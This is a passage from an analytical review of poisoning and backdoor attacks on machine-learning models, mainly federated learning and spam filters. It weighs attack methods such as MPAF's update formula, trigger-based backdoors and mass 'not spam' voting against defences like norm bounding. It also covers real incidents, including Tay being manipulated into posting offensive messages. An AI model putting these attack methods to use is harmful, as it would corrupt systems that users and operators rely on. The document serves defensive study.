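A bigger problem is that the paper reports the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. In the FEMNIST runs the server made 25,000 picks (50 devices in each of 500 rounds), so with 0.01% of devices malicious it would pick a malicious one two or three times on average. The attack has no effect until the first of these picks, and after it, according to the paper, the model can't learn any further. The reported accuracy therefore partly measures how far training got before that pick. This measure is reasonable for an operator who tests every version and keeps the best one, but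 not for a keyboard model that has to keep training to learn new words.

Small rounds also help the defender. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real systems can pick up to 5,000 devices per round. If 0.01% of devices are malicious, a round of 5,000 would include one every two rounds on average, compared with one every 200 rounds when each round has 50 devices. Plain averaging would then be seriously vulnerable to poisoning.

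### Limits on updates and on data

Norm bounding counters this with little computation. An update's norm is its length as a vector. The server sets a maximum length τ and multiplies any longer update by τ/length, which shrinks it to length τ without changing its direction. If τ is 2 and an attacker sends an update of length 1,000, the server cuts it to 2. In a round of 50 devices, that update then moves the average by at most 2/50, or 0.04.

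With norm bounding, neither kind of attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point at the shares of malicious devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic or, in most settings, at 1%. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, which are more elaborate rules, did about as well. Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie closest to other updates, and trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. But Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 devices, whereas norm bounding only measures the length of each update.

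The attacker still chooses the direction of his update, so small changes can add up. When 0.1% of devices sent false updates for 5,000 rounds, models protected by Multi-Krum or trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and those protected by norm bounding lost somewhat less than 5 points. That loss is modest given that 0.1% is ten times the realistic share, but a model that trains for years would go through many more rounds.

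The other simple defence is to cap the size of each device's dataset. The poisoned-data column in the table strongly favours the attacker, because each bad device trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples for FEMNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR10, while an honest one had about 20 or 50. More mislabelled data produces a longer and more harmful update. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited bad devices to 100 times the honest average, poisoned data had a negligible effect under every robust rule they tried, although under plain averaging the result varied with the dataset. The server can't count examples it never sees, so the app on the phone has to enforce the cap. This works against an attacker who only feeds the app bad data, but one who has broken into the app can ignore the cap and is restrained only by the limit on the update's length.

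Federated learning can also link a few dozen banks or hospitals. In simulations of this setup, poisoned records from a small share of customers had no effect, even under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test a bank that sends false updates, because they consider it implausible that a professionally run organisation under contract would do so or stay hacked for long.

### Who chose the percentages, and what a fake phone changes

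These findings depend on 0.1% and 0.01% being the right limits. Shejwalkar and colleagues took them from surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, including at a Google workshop on federated learning. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the best-known systems of this kind and would like people to trust it, but Google employees are also among the few people who know how such a system works. The other two were at the University of Massachusetts. Outsiders can rerun the experiments, which use public data, but they can't check the percentages in the same way.

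In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) dispute the percentages. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered the cost of compromising real phones, but an attacker can simulate phones instead. Free emulators imitate an Android device on an ordinary computer, and one machine can run many copies. The attacker fully controls these simulated phones and has no antivirus software to evade.

Fake phones have no genuine data to learn from, so Cao and Gong designed an attack that doesn't need any. The attacker picks a useless model with random weights, and in every round each fake phone sends

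λ × (useless model − current model)

where λ is a large number. All the fakes pull towards the same point, round after round. In a simulation with 1,000 genuine devices, ten fakes reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. With 100 fakes, trimmed mean and norm bounding together kept the model for recognising pictures of clothing at 68% accuracy at best, compared with 85% without an attack.

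Shejwalkar and colleagues had set this case aside by assuming that the operator already keeps fake devices out. They say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. This is sound advice, but it leaves the feasibility of poisoning dependent on how good those checks are, and what fake accounts cost in practice is a separate question.

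The low price of fake users doesn't change how much harm a given share of them does, though. For an app with a billion genuine users, matching Cao and Gong's 10% would take 100 million emulated phones. An attacker who managed 100,000 would have a share of only 0.01%, the level at which norm bounding worked well.

Later attacks are stronger but use similar shares of malicious devices. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, noticed that older attacks partly undo themselves, because they push a weight up in one round and down in the next. Their attacker picks a random direction for every weight at the start and never changes it. If the model isn't moving his way, which suggests a defence is filtering out his updates, he sends smaller ones. He doesn't need to know anything about the defence or anybody's data. Hu and Duan proved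 that no method of their type can guarantee to resist this steady push in one direction. With 240 fake devices added to 1,200 genuine ones, a sixth of the total, the model did little better than random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and training method. Eight of the nine training methods were defences. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices, with 1% of them taking part in each round, and also found that the harm grew with the malicious share. The lowest malicious share it tested was 1%, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for false updates.

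Their main result, that a simple limit on updates defeats indiscriminate attacks from very small groups, still holds. The newer attacks don't contradict it, because they involve much larger groups.

### The dispute over backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only indiscriminate attacks. They argue that these attacks threaten every user and can go unnoticed, since an operator who gets 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible. But an attacker who makes the effort to control thousands of phones may well want something more specific, such as a keyboard that recommends his restaurant.

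Sun and colleagues, mostly at Google, had already tested backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. The attack worked well when 3.3% of users were malicious, enough for one in every round, and weakened once the share fell below 1%. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2, so the server could cap the length of updates at 3 without hurting accuracy, and this largely stopped the backdoor. A cap of 5 did so only when the server also added a little random noise to the updates.

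However, the task favoured this defence, because honest users had correctly labelled sevens from the same people and their updates kept undoing the damage. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. With norm bounding, backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time, and one in a model that judges the mood of tweets worked about 43% of the time. A stricter limit might have stopped them, but it might also have harmed the models' normal performance. In the earlier *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor survived limits and noise when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, and the settings that stopped it also made the model much worse at its normal task.

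*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) addresses another argument for the defenders, that the server rarely picks the attacker and honest updates soon erase his work. In its attack, the attacker simulates the next few rounds before sending an update, using his own data in place of everyone else's, and adjusts the update until the backdoor survives them. In one test, the attacker tried to make a keyboard suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria is". The server used norm bounding, and the attacker took part in 50 of the first 500 rounds. Over the rest of training, the backdoor worked 31% of the time on average, compared with 11% for an older attack. With 100 malicious updates to a photograph classifier, the figures were 74% and 48%.

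Wen and colleagues stress that only 100 of the 20,000 contributions in the photograph test (0.5%) were malicious. But the attacker sent them all during the first quarter of training, when they made up 2% of contributions. In the keyboard test, malicious contributions made up 1% over the same period. Since the server picks devices at random, an attacker would normally need to control about 1% of all devices to supply 1% of the contributions, or ten million phones out of a billion.

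The attacker might need fewer phones if his trigger is rare. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that backdoors on unusual inputs succeed much more often, because other users' data hardly affects them. In centrally trained language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share for much the same reason. But federated learning dilutes each false update as rounds get larger. Under norm bounding, one false update carries a tenth of the weight in a round of ten devices, as in Wen and colleagues' tests, and a thousandth in a round of 1,000. These small changes could still accumulate, because updates from honest phones that never see the trigger may not undo them. Wen and colleagues simulated at most 2,000 users, so their results don't show whether a hundred thousand phones in a billion would be enough.

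*SoK* (2025), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of defences, covering 15 attacks and 17 defences. It shows how different the problem of indiscriminate attacks with false updates is from that of targeted attacks and backdoors. The table gives averages over many attacks for each problem, in that order. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with one the server computes from a small clean dataset. FLAME discards updates that point in unusual directions, shortens the rest and adds noise.

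| Defence | Accuracy under false updates: digits | The same: photographs | Success of targeted attacks: digits | The same: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, norm bounding clearly helps against false updates but hardly at all against backdoors. The benchmark had only 20 to 50 devices, all of which took part in every round, and in the tests that varied the share of malicious devices, that share ranged from 10% to 48%. Shejwalkar and colleagues called such conditions unrealistic, so the benchmark is useful for ranking defences but provides little evidence about a system with a billion phones. The ranking still undermines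 Shejwalkar and colleagues' suggestion that operators may not need anything more sophisticated than norm bounding, at least against backdoors.

More sophisticated defences can fail too. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 of them with one to four malicious devices out of 20. They explain that filters and limits stop malicious updates that are far from the honest ones, but miss subtle ones. Further training on clean data removes a subtle backdoor, but can't remove a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker who knows which type of defence he faces can therefore choose the kind of update it misses. The three best combinations of the two types withstood every attack the researchers tried, even from an attacker who saw all the honest updates before sending his own. The server needed a small clean dataset for this, 2,000 images in one case.

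Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME also require the server to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Sun and colleagues point out that norm bounding could still be used if each phone attached a cryptographic proof that its update was small enough, although in 2019 doing this efficiently was still a research problem. An operator that uses secure aggregation to protect its users therefore gives up many of the defences that work best against backdoors, and may be left with norm bounding, which barely works.

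## What has been observed in deployed systems

The best public record of outsiders trying to poison a live model comes from email. In 2018 Bursztein wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups report massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Google could see the reports arriving, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts happened. But Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts the spammers used, or how much the filter changed. The attacks may have failed completely or let some campaigns through for a few days. Spammers tried four times in a few months, which suggests they thought the method was worth repeating, though if their accounts were cheap enough, even a small chance of success would justify that.

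Google doesn't seem to have published later figures. A spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback", but Google declined to answer the outlet's direct questions. On his website, Bursztein asks readers not to treat old findings as descriptions of current products, so the four attempts are evidence only about Gmail in 2017 and 2018.

Attackers target the "not spam" button because few honest people press it. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used these clicks in its early years. One part of the system computed a reputation score for each address and domain by counting its spam and legitimate mail, using both the system's own verdicts and users' clicks. Another part learned classification rules. Both relied heavily on user reports, but many users hardly ever looked in their spam folders. An honest user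 who finds real spam there has no reason to click anything, so only attackers and people who make a mistake click "not spam" on it. A sender's reputation is especially vulnerable because false reports about one address are weighed only against other evidence about that address.

Attackers also use feedback to harm other people. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google against a competitor, and a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017. The ratings targeted the app's ranking and may never have been used to train a model. But when an operator uses complaints to label training data as spam, the same people can poison the model.

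### Millions of Hotmail accounts

In an earlier case, Microsoft sued a spammer named Boris Mizhen and several others in June 2010 over their use of Hotmail. According to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the defendants opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports, citing the complaint, that they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders.

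Microsoft ran two free programmes that gave bulk senders data about how Hotmail users received their mail. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that the complaint also accused the defendants of joining both under false pretences to get detailed data about their own mail. This data would have helped them learn how a private filter was responding to them, which is normally hard for an outsider.

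According to the complaint, the scheme worked partly by deceiving people. An associate of Mizhen's told Microsoft that the messages weren't spam and pointed to statistics showing that users had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft believed him and unblocked the messages. In this episode a person acted on the data that the false clicks had corrupted, but the clicks may also have changed the learned filter, since Microsoft explained in a blog post (2010) that Hotmail's SmartScreen filter trained on users' reports. The complaint contains one side's allegations. Microsoft had the logs, but as the plaintiff it also had a reason to emphasise the damage.

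The best measurement of this kind of attack is in *Spam or ham?* (2011), for which Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues analysed four months of users' votes at a large webmail provider. They found 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably hijacked and were using to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their method had a false-positive rate of 0.17% and was nearly ten times as effective as existing methods, which looked for hijacked accounts that send spam.

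Ramachandran and colleagues explain that the votes caused spam to receive legitimate labels, which let spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. This is stronger evidence of harm than Google's description, although 1.1 million is the number of accounts, not the amount of extra spam delivered, and one group may not have controlled them all. Still, it is more than three times the 303,000 accounts that an attacker would need to supply 1% of the imaginary service's training data.

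### Three safeguards and their gaps

Bursztein recommends capping contributions when sampling the training data and running both release tests, the side-by-side model comparison and the golden set. Each measure makes a broad attack harder, but a narrow attack can get past all of them.

Bursztein suggests that an operator could replace a fixed cap by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. If each report counted half as much as the one before, for example, an account could never have more influence than two full reports, however many it submitted. He also warns against giving too much weight to users' corrections in general.

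An attacker with enough accounts can defeat either kind of cap, and the Hotmail defendants allegedly had millions. At 200,000 messages a day, they would have made 6 million false reports in 30 days. Spread evenly over two million accounts, that is three reports each, so a cap of ten per account would not have stopped any of them. A cap also does little against an attack that needs only a few hundred examples.

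The side-by-side comparison will reveal a filter that has changed drastically in one release, but it could miss a narrowly targeted attack. Suppose an attacker wants to block a company that sends one in 100,000 of the messages on a service. If he succeeds completely, he changes the filter's verdict on 0.001% of the traffic. A spam filter's verdicts change far more than that whenever it learns about a new spam campaign. To find the attack, the operator would have to compare the models sender by sender and then distinguish it from thousands of legitimate changes.

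Comparing each model only with its predecessor also leaves room for a slow attack. An attacker who shifts the filter at each release by a tenth of the amount that would raise an alarm will have shifted it by the full amount after ten releases. Comparing the new model with one from several months earlier would expose this drift, but legitimate changes would also have accumulated over that period.

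A golden set is unlikely to protect such a small company either. A set of 10,000 randomly chosen messages would have about a 10% chance of including even one from the company in the example. For a 95% chance, it would need about 300,000 messages. An operator can deliberately include messages from banks, government agencies and other likely targets, but a small business targeted by a competitor is unlikely to be on the list.

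### Kaspersky poisons its own filter

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes such an attack, which the security company Kaspersky tried on DeepQuarantine, a neural network in its own spam filter. DeepQuarantine holds back suspicious email until the rest of the filter has had time to update and scan it again. The imaginary attacker wanted the filter to quarantine all mail from his employer's rival.

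DeepQuarantine uses only technical headers: their order, the name of the mail program, and the Message-Id, a unique code that the mail program gives each message. Its training labels come from the full spam filter, which examines the whole message. An outsider can therefore choose the label by imitating a rival's headers and putting obvious phishing links in the body. The full filter labels the message spam because of the links, but DeepQuarantine is trained only on the headers, so it learns to associate them with spam.

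To do this, the attacker has to know which headers the model uses and how Kaspersky builds its training data. He also has to send the messages to customers who have agreed to share data with the company. Kaspersky's researchers already knew the headers and how the training data was built, and they didn't send any messages. They added poisoned headers labeled "spam" directly to a sample of real data, in proportions from 0.1% to 10%. The experiment therefore tested how the model responds to poisoned training data, but not whether an outsider could get poisoned data into the training set.

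The researchers tried three versions of the attack. The first imitated the rival's headers, with a random code in the Message-Id. Some mail programs write the time into that code, so the second version put the model's release date there to make the model quarantine the rival's mail on that day. The third used a date a year later, because a real attacker is unlikely to know when the next release is due.

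| Attack | Poison share needed | Messages in a training set of 100 million | Did standard accuracy measures change? | Did Kaspersky's new test detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated headers | About 5% | 5 million | No | Yes |
| Release date as trigger | 0.1% | 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Date a year later as trigger | Not given | Not given | No | No |

According to Securelist, monitoring systems would probably notice 5 million malicious messages. It is much less clear whether they would notice 100,000, perhaps spread over a botnet.

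The date is an unusual trigger because the victim's own mail program adds it on the chosen day, so the attacker doesn't have to put it in any message after training. NIST describes backdoors as needing control over inputs at the time of use, but an attacker who can predict what the victim will send doesn't need this control. The attack works only if the victim's mail program writes the time in the Message-Id. Too much poison can also expose the attack. Once the model relied on the timestamp alone, it quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-Ids began with a timestamp.

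Measured accuracy didn't change, partly because the test data was poisoned too. The training and test samples contained the same share of malicious examples, as they would if an operator drew both from the same stream. A model that had learned to classify messages with the rival's headers as spam was therefore scored as correct on the malicious test examples. The rival's real messages were too small a part of the legitimate mail to affect the result.

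Kaspersky's countermeasure uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the scores that the old and new models give to legitimate mail. This distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. To find out how large a distance is normal, the researchers compared clean models trained on data from different periods. They rejected the usual statistical tests because with large samples the tests reported significant differences even between two clean models, and with small samples they often missed the targeted messages.

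This method detects poisoning more easily when the targeted company sends a larger share of the legitimate mail. If a company sends 1% of that mail and poisoning raises the model's score for its messages from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the company sends one message in 100,000, the distance is 0.000008, which could easily be too small to distinguish from normal differences. Securelist doesn't give the victim's share of the legitimate mail in the test, so it's hard to judge how well the method would protect a small company.

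The test could not detect the delayed backdoor because no current mail contained the future date. Securelist calls this the most dangerous result, but the backdoor would be hard to maintain through a year of updates. If Kaspersky retrained from scratch on a 30-day window, the poisoned mail would drop out of the training data about eleven months before the date arrived, unless the attacker kept sending it. The attack is a more serious threat to a model that keeps old mail in its training data or updates its existing weights.

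A successful attack would also do less harm than Securelist suggests. It warns that a biased model could cut off the rival's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers, but DeepQuarantine only delays mail. The full filter scans each message again afterwards and delivers it if no rule matches.

Kaspersky is describing its own product, and it chose the attacks, the defence and which results to publish. Its finding that the filter is vulnerable is fairly credible, since it gains little by admitting this. Its claim that the new test detects most such attacks deserves more caution, because Securelist gives no false-alarm rate and outsiders don't have the data to repeat the experiment.

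### Two famous cases

It is uncertain whether anyone corrupted a model's training data in the incidents involving VirusTotal and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though both are often listed as real poisoning attacks.

The *Case Studies Page* describes both. It is part of the forerunner of ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In the VirusTotal case, which PromptRiskDB dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that the uploader had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original. Several antivirus companies classified the variants as ransomware, although most of them wouldn't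 run.

The catalogue classifies this as poisoning because the variants entered the data that companies use to recognise the ransomware. The uploads happened, and Suciu and colleagues' experiment suggests that uploaded files often get the label an attacker wants. But the McAfee team's account doesn't identify any company that trained a model on the variants or any model that changed as a result. The antivirus verdicts don't show that a model was retrained either, because a detector that already recognised the original would probably flag close copies without retraining.

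The uploader's motive is unclear as well. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the current ATLAS entry, lists the culprit as unknown. Someone testing which changes antivirus products notice would have left much the same traces as someone trying to poison a model. Other databases repeat the story, but AVID (2023), for example, credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent confirmation.

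In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist and other offensive messages, and apologised that week in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to the ATLAS entry, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, Tay used conversations as training data, and a group of users skewed that data by feeding Tay offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function.

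A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean only that users had the bot repeat sentences on command, something it could do without learning from them. However, eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the bot began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive messages of its own. It may have learned to do so from poisoned conversations, but it could also have been responding to the current conversation or reproducing material from its original training data. Determining which happened would require Microsoft's training records.

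Tay was a much easier target than a spam filter because it answered in public within moments, so users could see what worked and share it.

### The doubters

Some spam filter developers thought poisoning was mostly a laboratory problem. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian filters, which score words much as SpamBayes does, and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

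His own experiment supported this view. He tried to weaken the evidence from every word associated with spam by filling a filter's memory with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter automatically trained on its own verdicts, so each message became another spam example. After 341,700 of them, the filter's detection rate had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%. It missed 101 of 3,417 real spam messages, so the attack took more than 3,000 malicious messages for each spam message that got through. An operator could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's memory, or by no longer training it on everything it classifies.

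Graham-Cumming also noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters thought poisoning had little effect, while companies selling other kinds of filter thought it worked. He worked on a Bayesian filter himself, POPFile, but he published his data and described attacks that succeeded.

His experiment was about getting spam into the inbox, which is harder than keeping legitimate mail out. The review mentions a 2004 study in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried to keep legitimate mail out by adding common English words to spam. The proportion of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack, two years after the review, was a much stronger version of this attack.

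But spammers weren't using it. Justin Mason, a spam-filter developer who co-wrote the 2004 study, responded to Nelson and colleagues' paper in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list (Mason, 2008). He wrote that the attack was very similar to his own and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He had good reason to look for them, so his observation deserves some weight. Spammers also had little to gain, because they make money when people read their mail, and blocking other people's mail helps them only indirectly.

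However, Mason was talking about messages stuffed with ordinary words. Two years later, Microsoft accused Mizhen of attacking Hotmail with false feedback, which directly helps the spammer and doesn't require carefully chosen words. Virus Bulletin (2010), which had published Graham-Cumming's review, responded to the lawsuit by warning developers that spammers can abuse filters that learn from users. The doubters were probably right that spammers ignored the attacks researchers had published, but spammers had found an easier way to poison the same kind of model. A developer whose filter runs on other people's servers would also have been unlikely to see false feedback inside a large webmail service.

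### How much silence proves

There is no well-documented public case in which an outsider poisoned a large private model and someone measured the effect on its predictions. How much we can infer from this depends on how likely it is that such a case would become public.

Suppose ten attacks succeeded, and each had a 50% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there hadn't been ten. With a 2% chance each, that figure would rise to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and a lack of reports would be almost no evidence against ten successful attacks.

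If an attack ruined a large mail service's spam filter for everybody, the public would probably learn of it, because millions of people would notice their mail in the wrong folders and the operator would have to explain. So it is unlikely that outsiders have often crippled large mail services by poisoning their filters. Narrow attacks are easier to miss. A contractor whose bid lands in the customer's spam folder will probably assume that the customer wasn't interested. Even if the customer finds the bid there, one misplaced message looks like an ordinary mistake.

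The operator may not notice either. Existing methods missed most of the 1.1 million suspicious accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found. An operator who finds an attack has good reasons to keep quiet, since the details could help the next attacker and worry customers. Google's engineers were careful even with much less sensitive information. Taylor and colleagues explain that sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would help users find mistakes, but also help spammers who regularly test whether their messages get through.

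Only the operator can examine a private stream for poisoning, whereas researchers can download public web pages and check them. Even an obvious failure is hard to interpret from outside. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for nearly five hours, and users saw misclassified mail and warnings about unscanned messages. They couldn't have ruled out sabotage from their inboxes alone. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary fault in one component made other systems retry their requests until they overwhelmed the spam checks. That failure was visible to users, but a filter poisoned to block one company's mail would display no warning.

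## What practitioners report and what access costs

Outsiders can't inspect a private stream, but they can interview the people who run one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each organisation, they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security.

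Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack, and four more named backdoored models. (The answers add up to 29, so the tally contains a small error.) The organisations may have been influenced more by publicity than by experience. The interviewers suspected that the chatbot Tay had made poisoning memorable, and one financial company cited Tay as its reason. Of the 25 organisations that said whether they had the tools to secure their models, 22 did not have them. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

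The sample was mostly large, security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe. The interviews show what such organisations feared in 2020, but not who could reach their training data.

### Who can reach the data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI, conducted between April and July 2023. Only 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said it was not accessible. A conventional backdoor requires access to both the training data and the model's inputs, and 4.7% of respondents reported giving third parties both.

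Grosse and colleagues then compared how much training data attackers alter in research papers with how much an outsider could alter in practice. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. To estimate the practical figure, they used the share of training data that came from public sources such as the internet. About 30% of respondents used no public data, 20% used some but less than a tenth, and at most 11% used a share in the range that researchers usually study.

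This is fair criticism of the research, but whether training data is public is a poor measure of whether an attacker can add to it. A mail provider could truthfully answer that third parties have no access to its training data and that none of it comes from public sources, even though strangers wrote most of it. The largest group in the survey, 32.8%, let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them no access to the training data or the model. Any of these operators who retrain on those inputs give outsiders a way to add training data. The questionnaire didn't cover whether or how often they do this, so we can infer little from the 6.6% about how many models an outsider could poison.

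About 16% of respondents allowed a third party fewer than 100 queries over the model's lifetime, and about as many set no limit. A low limit hampers attacks that need thousands of queries, but a poisoner may need only one query after each update to check whether the trigger works. At one test a day, 99 queries would last more than three months.

Many training sets were also small, with at least 23% of respondents training on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. By the volume formula from the opening example, an attacker would need only 1,010 malicious examples to make up 1% of a training set that has 100,000 benign ones.

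A more recent interview study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), was inspired by the work of Siva Kumar and colleagues. Its four hypotheses about industry concern people's backgrounds, how they learn about attacks, company policy, and factors such as time and money. None concerns access to training data or retraining. The best evidence on update schedules is still what individual operators disclose, such as Microsoft's disclosure of daily updates.

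### The attacks people remember

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, covered attacks they had experienced. About 17% reported that somebody had got around their AI systems in some way, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and only two of those were poisoning. One description was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

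A third respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. Another respondent had seen users try out different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse models, then share what they found. An outsider who wanted to poison those models would need the same kind of information.

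Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their data. This is a convincing reason for the respondent whose data came from the organisation's own clinical studies, but it would be much less so for a company that learns from its customers' clicks.

Two cases among 139 people do not establish an attack rate, because the respondents were volunteers and could report only attacks they had noticed. In the 2023 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100, but discarded the answers because they centred on 50 and varied widely.

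Ratings of concern are hard to interpret too. The 2022 questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents were less concerned about it overall than about the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The surveys are good evidence of what practitioners believe and how much access they think they allow, but not of how often poisoning is tried or succeeds.

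### Attackers who take the easy way

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners have reason to be uninterested, because they rarely meet the attackers that researchers study. The team, which included people from Meta and Norton, reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% experimented only on neural networks and 63% were about computer vision.

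They start from the fact that a model is one component of a larger system. A simpler rule may block an item before it reaches the model. Users often can't see the model's output, and what they do see may arrive late or reflect another component's decision. In those cases, an attacker who needs precise feedback can't proceed.

They add that attackers have budgets and choose the cheapest method that works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale marks costs more than calculating the best way to fool a model.

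The paper's case studies are about evasion, which means disguising an item so that a finished model misjudges it. Its argument applies only partly to poisoning. It gives reason to doubt that attackers will calculate the ideal poison from the model's weights, but no reason to doubt that they will press "not spam" from thousands of accounts. The attackers of Gmail and Hotmail used the kind of crude method that Apruzzese and colleagues would expect.

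If the model is only one component of a system, the operator can also reduce the risk elsewhere, for example by checking accounts more strictly or having people review unusual labels. But false feedback can also mislead people, as Microsoft alleged in the Hotmail case.

### When a defence is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic side of this argument precise. Suppose a model is normally right with probability A, a fraction p of its decisions are under attack, and every attack on it succeeds. A defended model resists the attacks but is less accurate by z. If all mistakes cost the same, the defence pays for itself only when

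z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and 1% of decisions under attack, a defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues built this model for evasion, but it also helps explain why operators neglect narrow poisoning. If an attacker targets a company that sends one in 100,000 messages, the limit falls to about 0.001 points.

The answer changes if the targeted mistakes are more expensive. If each costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same model gives a limit of

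z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

For r = 1,000, that is about 0.94 points. A contractor who loses a large bid to the spam folder might well put the cost that high, but the mail provider probably wouldn't, because it doesn't lose the contract. The people who could prevent a narrow attack therefore have much less reason to pay for prevention than its victims do.

### Putting a score on feasibility

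Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer operators a way to compare such risks without expert knowledge. The system's owner picks a type of attacker and fills in a questionnaire about him. For poisoning, the important questions are how easily he can get data into training, how easily he can influence labels, how often the model retrains, and how much feedback he receives, from full access to none. FRAME converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies those that matter for a given attack:

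feasibility = score 1 × score 2 × score 3 × …

It then rescales the product, multiplies it by the attack's success rate in published experiments, and combines the result with the harm the attack would do to give a risk score out of 10.

Multiplying the factor scores makes sense when an attack has to meet every requirement, since an attacker who can't get any data into training can't poison the model, however good their feedback is. But it also lowers poisoning's rank, because FRAME links a typical poisoning attack to eight or nine factors and a typical evasion attack to about five. If every factor scored 0.8, the product would be 0.33 for five factors and 0.13 for nine.

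Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real systems. One was an email security model facing an outsider who could send messages and see whether they arrived. The three highest-ranked threats to it were evasion attacks, with a top score of 7.48, and the next two were attacks on privacy, so poisoning did not make the top five. The ranking seems sensible for an attacker who only wants his mail delivered, because a disguised message can get through immediately, while poisoning has no effect until the model is retrained.

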